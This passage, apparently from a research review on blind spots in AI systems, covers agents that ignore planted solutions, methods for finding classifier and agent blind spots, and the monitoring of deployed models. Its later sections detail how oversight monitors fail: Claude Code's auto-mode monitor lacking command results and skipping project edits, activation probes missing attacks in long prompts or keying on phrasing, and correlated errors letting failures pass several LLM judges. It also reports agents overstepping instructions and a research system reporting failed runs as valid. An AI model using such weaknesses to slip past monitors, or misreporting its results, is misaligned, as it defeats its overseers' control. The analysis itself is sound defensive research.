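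Neither argument works for AppWorld. The help text there openly offers the complete solution, no version of the experiment used a neutral label, and extra reasoning made almost no difference. So the paper makes the cheating explanation unlikely for Terminal-Bench but doesn't rule it out for AppWorld, the source of its most striking figures. The 95% rate under instructions to run the file doesn't rule it out either, because those instructions also give permission. A more informative test would be to tell agents that they may use anything they find, or to plant plainly legitimate help, such as a colleague's note about the cause of a bug.

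### What the fine-tuning comparison supports

Engländer and colleagues suspected training was the deeper cause. They fine-tuned Command A Reasoning separately on terminal tasks, AppWorld tasks and software bugs, and compared the results. The last column below shows the interaction rate divided by the discovery rate.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Saw the solution | Used it | Used it, as a share of runs that saw it |
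|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal tasks | Terminal-Bench | 79.7% | 50.3% | 63% |
| AppWorld | Terminal-Bench | 65.2% | 40.8% | 63% |
| Software bugs | Terminal-Bench | 72.9% | 47.5% | 65% |
| Terminal tasks | AppWorld | 90.8% | 6.3% | 7% |
| AppWorld | AppWorld | 98.4% | 3.7% | 4% |
| Terminal tasks | SWE-Bench | 93.9% | 14.8% | 16% |
| Software bugs | SWE-Bench | 93.0% | 21.5% | 23% |

The paper concludes that training on a narrow set of tasks suppresses curiosity. The AppWorld results fit this conclusion, since the model trained on AppWorld used the solution less often than the one trained on the broader set of terminal tasks. But on Terminal-Bench, the three models were about equally likely to use a solution once they had seen it, so their interaction rates differed almost entirely because of how often they saw it. On SWE-Bench, the model trained on software bugs used the solution more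 often than the one trained on terminal tasks, although that comparison uses only one training run of each.

The comparison also covers only fine-tuned models. It doesn't include the interaction rate of the model they started from, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning raised or lowered that rate.

Engländer and colleagues' explanation is still plausible. In the training examples, the results of a command nearly always fit the agent's plan, so a model learns to look for what it expects and rarely needs to change course. They also kept only the shortest successful run for each training task, which would tend to remove detours. They tried three kinds of training to encourage agents to use what they find, including examples in which files disappeared and came back partway through a task, but none raised interaction. Training may well be why agents ignore what they see, but these experiments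 don't establish it.

### What counts as curiosity

Engländer and colleagues call the missing ability "environmental curiosity", meaning that an agent recognises and investigates unexpected but relevant observations. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) defines curiosity more strictly. It cites the planted-solution results as evidence that agents don't learn from what they find, but opening the file would not be enough to meet its definition. The paper requires a curious agent to predict how its environment will respond to its actions and to improve those predictions from what it observes during the task. The agent must choose some actions because it expects to learn from them, and retain what it learned after the observations have left its context (the text the model can currently read). For open-ended work, it must also choose for itself what to investigate.

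These conditions come from research on reinforcement learning. Some early systems rewarded an agent for observations it had failed to predict, which caused the "noisy TV" problem. If a screen shows a series of fair coin flips, even the best predictor has an average penalty of 1 bit per flip, so the reward never runs out and the agent may keep watching forever. Later systems rewarded the reduction in prediction error. For fair coin flips that reduction is zero, so the agent gets no reward for watching.

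Amayuelas and colleagues argue that current agents fall short because a language model's weights stay fixed while it works. One reply is that models can improve their predictions during a task by learning from their context. They grant that this may satisfy the conditions about making and improving predictions, but say that the agent still picks its actions for the sake of the task and loses what it learned once the context runs out.

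That description fits most agents, but fixed weights don't seem to be the obstacle. Amayuelas and colleagues themselves say the WorldLLM system meets all four basic conditions without changing any weights. It keeps written hypotheses about its environment, has a language model revise them, and chooses actions using signals such as how badly the hypotheses predicted the outcome.

Their definition shows a limitation of planting solutions. They propose testing whether an agent prefers the more informative of two actions that are about equally useful for its task. Opening a file that contains the answer is both informative and extremely useful, so even an agent with no curiosity, which cared only about finishing, should open it. Ignoring the file is therefore a failure to pursue the task well, whatever it implies about curiosity. The looser definition is also closer to what someone needs when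 they rely on an agent to notice a warning, because the agent has to recognise the warning and follow it up but need not remember anything for the next task.

### How far the results extend to newer models

We can't infer much from either study about the strongest models of late 2026. The newest model Shin tested, Opus 4.8, was largely unaffected, and Engländer and colleagues tested only open-weight models. Both studies found large differences between models, so we can't assume that the rates carry over. Performance improved with reasoning effort, which is some reason to expect stronger agents to use more of what they find, but GPT-5's failure in Shin's tests suggests that reasoning alone does not widen what a model reports. Guo and colleagues found large differences even within GPT-6. With the question about visibility included, GPT-6 Astra chose the hidden block in only 2 of 800 replies,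 but adding that question made the cheaper GPT-6 models choose it more often.

In contrast to the planted solutions, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) provides some evidence that agents do use such signals. Agents built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 often took unexpected openings in their test environments when they got stuck. But an agent can act on a signal without reporting it. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), which tests agents that use risky third-party add-ons, has a category called "silent safe completion" for cases where the agent avoids the danger and finishes the task but never warns the user, who may then run into the same danger next time.

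Research agents can also accept results that should make them suspicious. *InquiTree* (2026) gave agents plausible but false experimental results and counted a false result as spotted only if the agent immediately repeated the study. This measure is strict, since an agent that doubted a result but checked it another way would count as having missed it. The agents tended to trust what the environment returned, and *InquiTree* suggests that a longer record of earlier results may make this worse.

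*Agon* (2026) presents an automated research system and describes failures that nobody had planted. The system trained a robot policy that never touched its target object in 1,280 episodes, yet every episode was reported as completing normally. In other robot experiments, videos showed objects floating and grippers closing on empty air. A person watching could see at once that something was wrong, but the system treated the videos as normal evidence and kept reporting the runs as valid.

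## How to find blind spots that nobody has listed

Probes and planted files don't help with failures like the floating objects in Agon's robot videos, because a researcher has to decide what to look for before training a probe or writing a file. Other methods start from a system's errors, activations or disagreements with another system, and someone works out the feature afterwards.

### Grouping a classifier's errors

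Suppose an image classifier gets 95% of its test images right, but many of the images it gets wrong show snow on the ground. A slice is a group of inputs that share a describable property and on which a model does badly. Slice discovery methods search for such groups without being given a list of properties to check. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple method called PlaneSpot.

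PlaneSpot takes all the test images with the same correct label, such as "zebra", and runs the classifier on them. For each image, it records the activations just before the output (the image's embedding) and the classifier's confidence in the correct label. It compresses the embedding to two numbers, so that images the classifier represents as similar lie close together on a plane. The confidence, multiplied by an adjustable weight, becomes a third number. A standard clustering algorithm then groups images that are close on all three. PlaneSpot ranks each group by its error rate times its number of errors, so 40 errors in 50 images (a score of 32) rank above 5 errors in 5 images (a score of 5). A person then looks at the top groups and tries to say what the images in each have in common.

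Such methods are hard to test on an ordinary classifier because nobody has a full list of its blind spots. Plumb and colleagues therefore built SpotCheck, which creates classifiers with known blind spots. It generates pictures of simple shapes and trains networks to detect whether a picture contains a square. It mislabels every training picture in certain groups, such as pictures with both a square and a circle. The trained networks were about 99% accurate outside these groups and wrong on nearly every picture inside them.

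Plumb and colleagues tested four methods on 100 such networks, each with one to three planted blind spots. For each method, they considered only the groups with at least 80% of their images inside a blind spot, and counted the blind spot as found if those groups together contained at least 80% of its images. They then planted blind spots in networks trained on real photographs and lowered both thresholds to 50%.

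| Method | Embedding | Blind spots found, shapes | False groups, shapes | Blind spots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | The classifier's own | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | The classifier's own | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | CLIP's | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | A separate classifier's | 43% | 3% | 9% |

Even with the looser thresholds, the best method missed about half of the blind spots in the photographs. All four methods found a smaller share when a network had more blind spots, often because they merged two blind spots into one group. Narrow blind spots, such as "elephants with people", were harder to find than broad ones, such as "zebras". With the shapes, every method did worse if the blind spot depended on whether the square was in the upper half of the picture. Two settings of Spotlight did equally well on average but differed in how well they found narrow and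 broad blind spots. Someone with a real classifier can't easily choose between such settings, because that requires knowing the blind spots already.

The planted blind spots may also be unusually easy to find. To get one group almost entirely wrong and everything else right, a network must be able to recognise that group and have learned the wrong answer for it. Many natural blind spots could instead arise because the network cannot tell the group apart from other inputs, and Plumb and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to those.

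### Whether people can name the failure

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested the last step, in which a person describes the group, using the natural errors of a network that detects objects in photographs. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of 20 images and wrote down where they thought the network did badly. A third of the groups came from PlaneSpot, a third from Domino, and a third were random samples of errors.

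Johnson and colleagues then looked for images that fitted each description, and found enough to test 136 of the 180 descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object.

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
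| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The test may have favoured Domino, because Domino uses CLIP to form its groups and Johnson and colleagues also used CLIP to find the images for testing each description.

A description that matched most of the images in a group was no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for all PlaneSpot and Domino groups. This can happen because the methods select for errors. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 180 of 200 photographs of zebras with people. A method that groups the other 20 together shows the user 20 misclassified photographs of zebras with people, although the classifier is 90% accurate on such photographs.

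People also disagreed about how to describe the same group. Three students described each one, and their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the PlaneSpot and Domino groups and all different for 30%. A description is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test on new images, including images that the classifier got right.

### Learning from corrections to an agent

An agent may have several acceptable actions in the same situation, so its mistakes can't simply be listed as wrong labels. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for finding blind spots in agents that learn in a simulator and then work in an environment with features the simulator lacked. An MIT CSAIL news article, *Identifying artificial intelligence “blind spots”*, gives the example of a driverless car whose sensors can't distinguish an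 ambulance from a large white car.

Suppose a person sits in a self-driving car and takes the wheel whenever it does something unacceptable. The car drives past a large white vehicle ten times, and the person intervenes once, because that vehicle is an ambulance. The car can't distinguish the ambulance from the other vehicles, so all ten cases count as one situation with nine "acceptable" labels and one "unacceptable" label. Ramakrishnan and colleagues count a situation as a blind spot if the agent's action is unacceptable in any of the real states that look the same to the agent. One correction is therefore enough to identify a blind spot, even though a majority vote would label the situation safe. Nine acceptable labels alone can't rule one out, because the car may not have encountered an ambulance yet.

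To put numbers on this, suppose 5% of situations are blind spots, and the agent's action is unacceptable 10% of the time in each of them. In a safe situation, the person never intervenes. After ten acceptable labels, the probability that a situation is a blind spot is

0.05 × 0.9¹⁰ / (0.05 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.95) ≈ 1.8%

Demonstrations give weaker evidence. The person drives, and the method compares each of the person's actions with what the agent would have done. A mismatch may be harmless because both actions may be acceptable. The last column of the table is based on assumed mismatch rates of 2% in safe situations and 10% in blind spots.

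| Labels against the agent, out of 10 | Majority vote | Probability of a blind spot, from corrections | Probability of a blind spot, from demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| 1 | Safe | 100% | 11% |
| 2 | Safe | 100% | 40% |
| 3 | Safe | 100% | 78% |

In practice, nobody knows these rates in advance, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues estimate them with the Dawid–Skene algorithm, a common method for combining unreliable labels. The algorithm starts with a guess, based on each situation's average label, about whether the situation is a blind spot. It uses these guesses to estimate how often safe situations and blind spots get each label, then revises the guesses, and repeats these two steps until the estimates settle. A classifier then extends the results to situations without labels, and the agent asks for help when the estimated probability of a blind spot is above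 a threshold.

The threshold for asking for help should depend on how bad a mistake would be. If a mistake is 100 times as bad as asking for help, an agent that is right nine times in ten should ask, because acting alone is on average ten times as bad as asking.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on two simple video games, using a program as the overseer instead of a person. In their version of FlappyBird, flying high near copper pipes carried a large penalty, but the agent couldn't see what the pipes were made of. With a lenient overseer, the agent scored about −316 if it never asked for help and 13 if it always asked. After learning from corrections, it scored −125 and asked 14% of the time. When it learned instead from demonstrations, with the overseer reviewing each mismatch afterwards, it scored −373, worse than if it never asked. An expert flies low near copper pipes, so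 the demonstrations contained little about the dangerous positions the agent would get into.

The method assumes that blind spots correlate with something the agent can perceive, such as a vehicle's size. It can therefore flag large white vehicles, but it can't distinguish the ambulances among them, and a person still has to work out what is missing.

*A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021) tries to infer from an agent's behaviour which feature the agent is missing. In a simulated grid world, an agent could not distinguish red from green, and the method estimated that the agent was missing colour and which colour it was assuming. When the agent's actions were 30% noise, a version of the method that didn't allow for noise attributed random errors to additional blind spots.

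### Generating inputs that a network merges

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for merged inputs without starting from any mistake. They ran a network on a natural image or sound and recorded its activations at one layer. They then started with random noise and repeatedly adjusted it to reduce

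‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

where f gives the activations at that layer, x is the natural input and x′ is the adjusted noise. If this distance gets close enough to zero, x′ is a model metamer, an input that this layer and all later ones represent almost exactly like the original. Metamers from early layers usually resemble the original closely, because those layers have discarded little.

People then sorted the image metamers into 16 categories. For all ten standard image networks, they did worse on metamers from later layers, and were close to chance on those from the last layers. Many of these images looked like noise, although the network still classified them like the original. People also failed to recognise most of the words in late-layer metamers from two speech networks. Networks trained without labels gave similar results. Training on adversarial inputs made metamers easier to recognise,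 but those from late layers were still harder than natural images.

A metamer is direct evidence of loss at encoding, since two very different inputs have nearly the same representation. But it may have little practical importance. If a network represents a photograph of a dog and a patch of noise almost identically, this does no harm unless such noise turns up in use. Finding a metamer also doesn't identify the missing feature.

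Other networks also usually failed to recognise a standard network's late-layer metamers, and their accuracy closely tracked people's. Feather and colleagues conclude that many of the merges are peculiar to one network. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) report consistent results in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, where they matched the activations of several networks at once. Metamers from sets of convolutional networks looked natural and were recognisable even at late layers, but those from sets of standard transformers were neither.

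The search method also affects which merges turn up. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a search that doesn't need gradients (measures of how each pixel affects the activations). It found images further from the original than metamers are. For standard networks, other networks recognised the images it found for late layers much more often than late-layer metamers. A search that finds no worrying merges is therefore weak evidence that there are none. Researchers have also applied metamers beyond images and sounds, as in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025).

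### Comparing two networks

If many merges are peculiar to one network, a second network can help find them among natural inputs. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched large image collections for pairs that CLIP encodes as nearly identical (cosine similarity above 0.95) but that DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text, encodes as quite different (below 0.6). People then wrote 300 questions about the differences within 150 of these pairs, such as which way a dog is facing. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly.

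GPT-4 sorted the questions into nine visual patterns, including orientation, counting and viewpoint. Larger CLIP models and more training data helped with only two of the nine. Two vision-language models built on CLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, tended to do badly on the same patterns as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. This suggests that their weaknesses come from the CLIP encoder, though each correlation rests on only nine patterns, and both models date from 2023.

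This kind of search can find only the distinctions that the second network keeps. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) compared CLIP with DINO in both directions and found that DINO responded more than CLIP to colour but less to changes in orientation. A search that uses a similar encoder as the reference could therefore miss some of CLIP's failures on orientation. It is also not easy to repair blind spots using the second network. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) trained three CLIP models to match DINOv2's embeddings more closely, which raised their accuracy on such pairs by only 2 to 3 percentage points.

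A pair of images can differ in many ways, so it may be easier to identify the feature from a larger group. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, look for groups of inputs that network A represents as similar and network B does not. For each input, they rank all the others by distance in each network. If d_A and d_B are the ranks of the same neighbour in the two networks, the difference score is

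tanh(γ × (d_A − d_B) / min(d_A, d_B))

where tanh keeps the score between −1 and 1, and γ controls how quickly it reaches those limits. Suppose an input's nearest neighbour in A is only its 101st nearest in B. The fraction is then −100. If the ranks are 500 and 600, it is only −0.2, because neither network treats those two inputs as close. The method clusters inputs with strongly negative scores and shows a person 9 to 25 examples from each cluster.

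Kondapaneni and colleagues tested this on differences they had created, such as by removing the score for spotted wings from one of two otherwise identical representations of bird photographs. Their method produced a group that mixed birds with and without spotted wings, which pointed to the missing feature. An older method showed nearly the same images for both representations. The new method needs no labels, but without them it can't tell a harmful merge from a harmless one. When they compared two versions of CLIP on photographs of maple trees, only some of the differences the method found matched differences in classification accuracy.

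*Learning to Group and Order* (2026) provides some evidence that disagreements between encoders are informative. It trained vision-language models on image pairs, and pairs that were close in CLIP but far apart in DINO improved performance on other tasks more than pairs chosen only for being close in CLIP. The proposed explanation is that a model can often tell the images in the second kind of pair apart by simple cues such as colour or layout.

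### Automating the search

Language models can now help suggest what a group of errors has in common. *GH-ESD* (2025), from researchers at Apple, reverses the usual order for systems that detect or outline objects. A language model first proposes conditions under which the system might fail, drawing on general knowledge and evidence from images. A vision-language model then finds objects that meet each condition, and a statistical test checks whether errors increase with it. This test addresses the main problem in the human study, where people's descriptions often sounded right but were wrong. But the method can find a failure only if the language model proposes it and the vision-language model recognises examples of it. It may therefore miss a blind spot that the vision-language model shares with the system under test.

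*CB-SLICE* (2026) objects to using outside models, because their explanations may be unrelated to how the tested model reaches its answers. It instead groups errors by the tested model's own scores for human-defined concepts. This ties the explanations more closely to the model's decisions, but the method works only for models that use such concepts, and it could have trouble describing a failure that depends on a concept nobody defined.

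A search can find a blind spot that nobody has described, as Wang and colleagues showed by training an adversary against KataGo. This kind of search needs an automatic way to detect failure, such as a lost game, and enough attempts to find a failure.

### Matching the method to the loss

| Method | What someone must supply | Losses it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Slice discovery | Correct labels, an embedding that keeps the failing group together, a person who can name it | Any that cause errors |
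| Corrections to an agent | A person or better-equipped system that notices mistakes, inputs that go along with the missing feature | Loss at the sensor, and any other that affects actions |
| Metamers | Access to the network's activations, a person or second network to judge the results | Loss at encoding |
| Comparing networks | Inputs that differ in the feature, a second network that keeps the distinction, a person who can name it | Loss at encoding |
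| Hypotheses from a language model | Correct labels, models that can propose the condition and recognise examples of it | Any that cause errors |
| Trained adversary | An automatic measure of failure, many attempts | Any that affect the outcome |

Methods that start from errors or actions don't show where the system loses information. Once they suggest a feature, such as snow, probing the system for it and changing it in the image can help locate the loss. If the sensor doesn't capture the feature, looking at the system's inputs won't reveal what the failures share. For example, someone in a car can see an ambulance's lights even if the car's sensors don't capture them, but a person who later looks through the recordings may find nothing that distinguishes the failures.

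None of these methods was designed to find loss in report or action, since they don't compare a system's behaviour under different instructions. Slice discovery could be adapted by running the same inputs under an open and a narrow instruction, then grouping the cases where the system mentions a problem only under the open instruction. Shin made the same comparison with urgent findings chosen in advance, but grouping the differences could reveal omissions that nobody had thought to test for.

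## What blind spots mean for monitoring deployed systems

A search before deployment won't find every blind spot, so people also monitor systems while they run. What a monitor can recover depends on where the system loses the signal.

| Where the signal is lost | Ask the system again | Read its activations | Give its input to another system | Add a separate sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the sensor | No | No | No | Yes |
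| At encoding | Rarely | No | Yes, if that system keeps the feature | Yes |
| In use | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, if that system uses the feature | Yes |
| In report or action | Often | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Yes" means only that the monitor can get the information, which it may still overlook.

If a sensor fails to capture information, only a separate sensor can help. Volvo's emergency braking, which had its own radar, could have served as an independent monitor in the Tempe crash if Uber had not switched it off. If the sensor captures the information but the system loses it when encoding the input, a second system may still find it in the raw input. Asking the original system again helps only if the question changes how the system encodes the input, which can happen in a language model.

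A probe may still find a feature that the model fails to use, but correcting the model's answer is harder. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), steering activations using a hallucination probe failed to correct errors in all seven models tested. In models with more than 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its own output also detected hallucinations about as well as the probe, or better. According to the paper, such probes therefore have a narrow use, which is to flag possible hallucinations before the model writes anything.

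Information lost in reporting is the easiest to recover, because asking another question may be enough. For example, Shin's open-ended critic identified all 24 omitted findings.

### A monitor with missing inputs

A monitor can have the same blind spots as the system it monitors. In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a language model approves or blocks the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, which might persuade the monitor to make a bad decision, and the results of commands, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

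This protects the monitor but also removes information it needs. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the monitor can't distinguish a job name the agent looked up from one it made up. The monitor also doesn't check edits to files inside the user's project. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that the monitor missed a far larger share of dangerous actions than the 17% Anthropic had reported, partly because of those unchecked edits.

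More input can make a monitor better or worse, depending on what is added. When Anthropic tried including the explanations and results, the monitor did worse on real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Information about the environment did help. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the monitor more context, such as whether a code repository is public, because the same upload can be routine or a leak depending on where it goes. The monitor's miss rate on Apollo's attacks then fell from 12% to 7%, and the monitor also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

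In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in real sessions, the monitor recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action, so missing inputs don't explain these misses. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

### Activation probes in deployment

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the most detailed published account of probes built for a deployed model. It describes probes trained on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini. Probes read activations the model already computes, so running one takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to have a language model check each prompt.

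The main difficulty was long prompts. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. A standard linear probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in an attack scores +5 and every harmless token scores −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is +2, and the probe raises an alarm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, about the length they tested, the average is −0.999, and the probe misses the attack even though the activations still contain the evidence.

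One remedy is to use the highest score of any short stretch of text instead of the average. The probe selected for further experiments takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest.

| Monitor | Missed, short attacks | Missed, attacks in long prompts | Missed, attacks over several turns | False alarms, long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
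| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

The linear probe that used the highest running average missed few attacks, but it also flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security. The selected probe was more balanced but still missed about a quarter of the attacks that built up over several turns. Kramár and colleagues got their lowest error by using the probe's classification when its score was extreme and sending the remaining 8% or so of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the error bars are wide. This arrangement can't correct the probe's mistakes with extreme scores, because Flash never receives those prompts.

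Probes trained on less varied data can fail much more badly. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate one set of harmful prompts from one set of ordinary ones. The probes were over 98% accurate on new examples from the same sets, but they detected between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two unfamiliar harmful sets, depending on the model and training data.

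To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers replaced the harmful part of each prompt, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When the researchers reworded the harmless prompts, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes had mostly learned how the prompts in one dataset were phrased.

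This doesn't show that the language models fail to represent harm, since phrasing alone was enough to separate the two training sets. Kramár and colleagues included harmless security questions in their training data, and the probe they selected gave false alarms on 7% of new ones. Phrasing is not the only problem. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports that deception probes for Gemma 3 models scored above 0.96 AUC on clean benchmarks but were fragile when the inputs changed. A probe's test score therefore indicates how well it will work in deployment only if the test inputs resemble the deployment inputs.

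### Monitors that make the same mistakes

A second language model seems a natural way to catch what a first one misses, but the two may have learned to miss the same things. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. For multiple-choice questions, they start with the probability that the two models pick the same option:

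c_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o)

Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the models give to option o, and the sum runs over the options. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so Goel and colleagues calculate how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. If every question has k options, this is

c_exp = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

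where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option. The similarity is then

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

κ is 0 if the models agree only as often as independent models would, and it is at most 1. Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each, always with full confidence, and each gets 80 right. Both are right on 72 questions and both are wrong on 12. Independent models with the same accuracy would be expected to agree at a rate (c_exp) of about 0.653. κ is 0.45 if the two models give the same wrong answer on 9 of the 12 questions, and 0.19 if their wrong answers always differ.

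Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge answers from 39 models without seeing the correct solutions. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves (average correlation 0.84). More accurate models also tend to be more similar to a good judge, but the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was right more often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

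Among 130 models, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. These results are correlations on multiple-choice tests, so they don't establish why the models make similar mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with a simpler measure: how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models, whichever company made them. This matters for monitoring because a judge that shares a model's wrong answer marks it as right.

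### What a second monitor adds

Kim and colleagues measured what happens once both models are wrong. The value of a second monitor also depends on how often both are wrong at once. Suppose each monitor misses a share m of failures, and r is the correlation between their misses, with a miss counted as 1 and a catch as 0. The variance of each is m(1 − m), so by the definition of correlation

P(both miss) = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

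If two monitors each miss 10% of failures and their misses are independent, only 1% of failures get past both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.6, the share that gets past both is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09, or 6.4%.

| Correlation | Failures both miss | Share of the first monitor's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 54% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |
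| 1 | 10% | 0% |

A correlation near 0.6 is realistic for current models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with reference labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. With that correlation and m at 8%, the formula gives a shared error rate of 4.8%, compared with 0.64% for independent judges. The paper reports that the judges made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

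Using a different company's model didn't help. The average correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between frontier models and smaller open-weight ones, but the smaller models were right 66% of the time. A majority vote of five small and six frontier models was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

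Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels. If 3% of the labels were wrong and the judges' real errors were independent, the measured errors of judges with 92% measured accuracy would still have a correlation of about 0.3. Hossain and colleagues found that adding label noise hardly changed their results for ten open-weight judges, but those judges make so many errors that a few bad labels matter less. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied small models' rough numerical estimates and found that bad labels were not the main cause of shared error. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the effect of extreme items, and removing the 5.5% of items with suspect answers changed the average error by only 5.3%.

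Some shared errors don't come from labels. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five frontier models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and found 104 names of nonexistent software packages that all five had invented. An attacker could register some of these names and publish malicious code under them. Another language model reviewing code that uses one of these names might accept it, but checking the package registry shows whether the package exists.

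With three or more monitors, the correlations between pairs no longer determine how often all of them miss the same failure. Suppose three monitors each miss half of all failures, and every pair is uncorrelated. If the number of monitors that miss a failure is always odd, with each combination equally likely, all three miss a quarter of failures. If the number is always even, they never all miss. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this in general and tests it on 67 models. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while a standard model based on pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The observed figure rests on only 17 problems, but Chen found a similar excess on coding tasks.

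Vision-language models also tend to ignore the same images. In the blurring experiment, Zhang ranked the questions for each model by how much the blur changed its answer, and the rankings had an average correlation of 0.40 between models. A second vision-language model is therefore a poor choice for finding cases where the first ignored the image.

### False alarms when failures are rare

A monitor also has to leave harmless cases alone. Anthropic reports that a fast filter in auto mode flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower reasoning step then rechecks the flagged actions. Together, the two steps block 0.4% of harmless actions and miss 17% of dangerous ones.

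Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous. In a million actions, the two versions of the monitor would do the following.

| Monitor | Dangerous actions caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 93 | about 85,000 | 0.1% |
| Filter and reasoning step | 83 | about 4,000 | 2% |

If 1 action in 10,000 were dangerous, 98% of the full monitor's alarms would be false, even though it is right about 99.6% of harmless actions. If 1 in 100 were dangerous, 68% of its alarms would be real. For half of its alarms to be real at 1 in 10,000, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.008%.

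Serious failures may be at least this rare. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of records from its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and no real conversation triggered a highest-severity alert. These alert counts exclude any failures the monitor missed.

The miss rate is also hard to measure because failures are rare. Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. Each case was an action that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged later, so the test can't include dangers that everyone overlooked.

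Open-ended monitoring raises more false alarms because it looks for more kinds of problem, and each check can be wrong. If a monitor checks for 20 kinds of problem, and each check independently gives a false alarm on 0.4% of harmless cases, it will flag 7.7% of them. Adding a second monitor also increases false alarms if either one can raise an alarm. Requiring both to agree reduces false alarms, but then a failure gets through if either monitor misses it.

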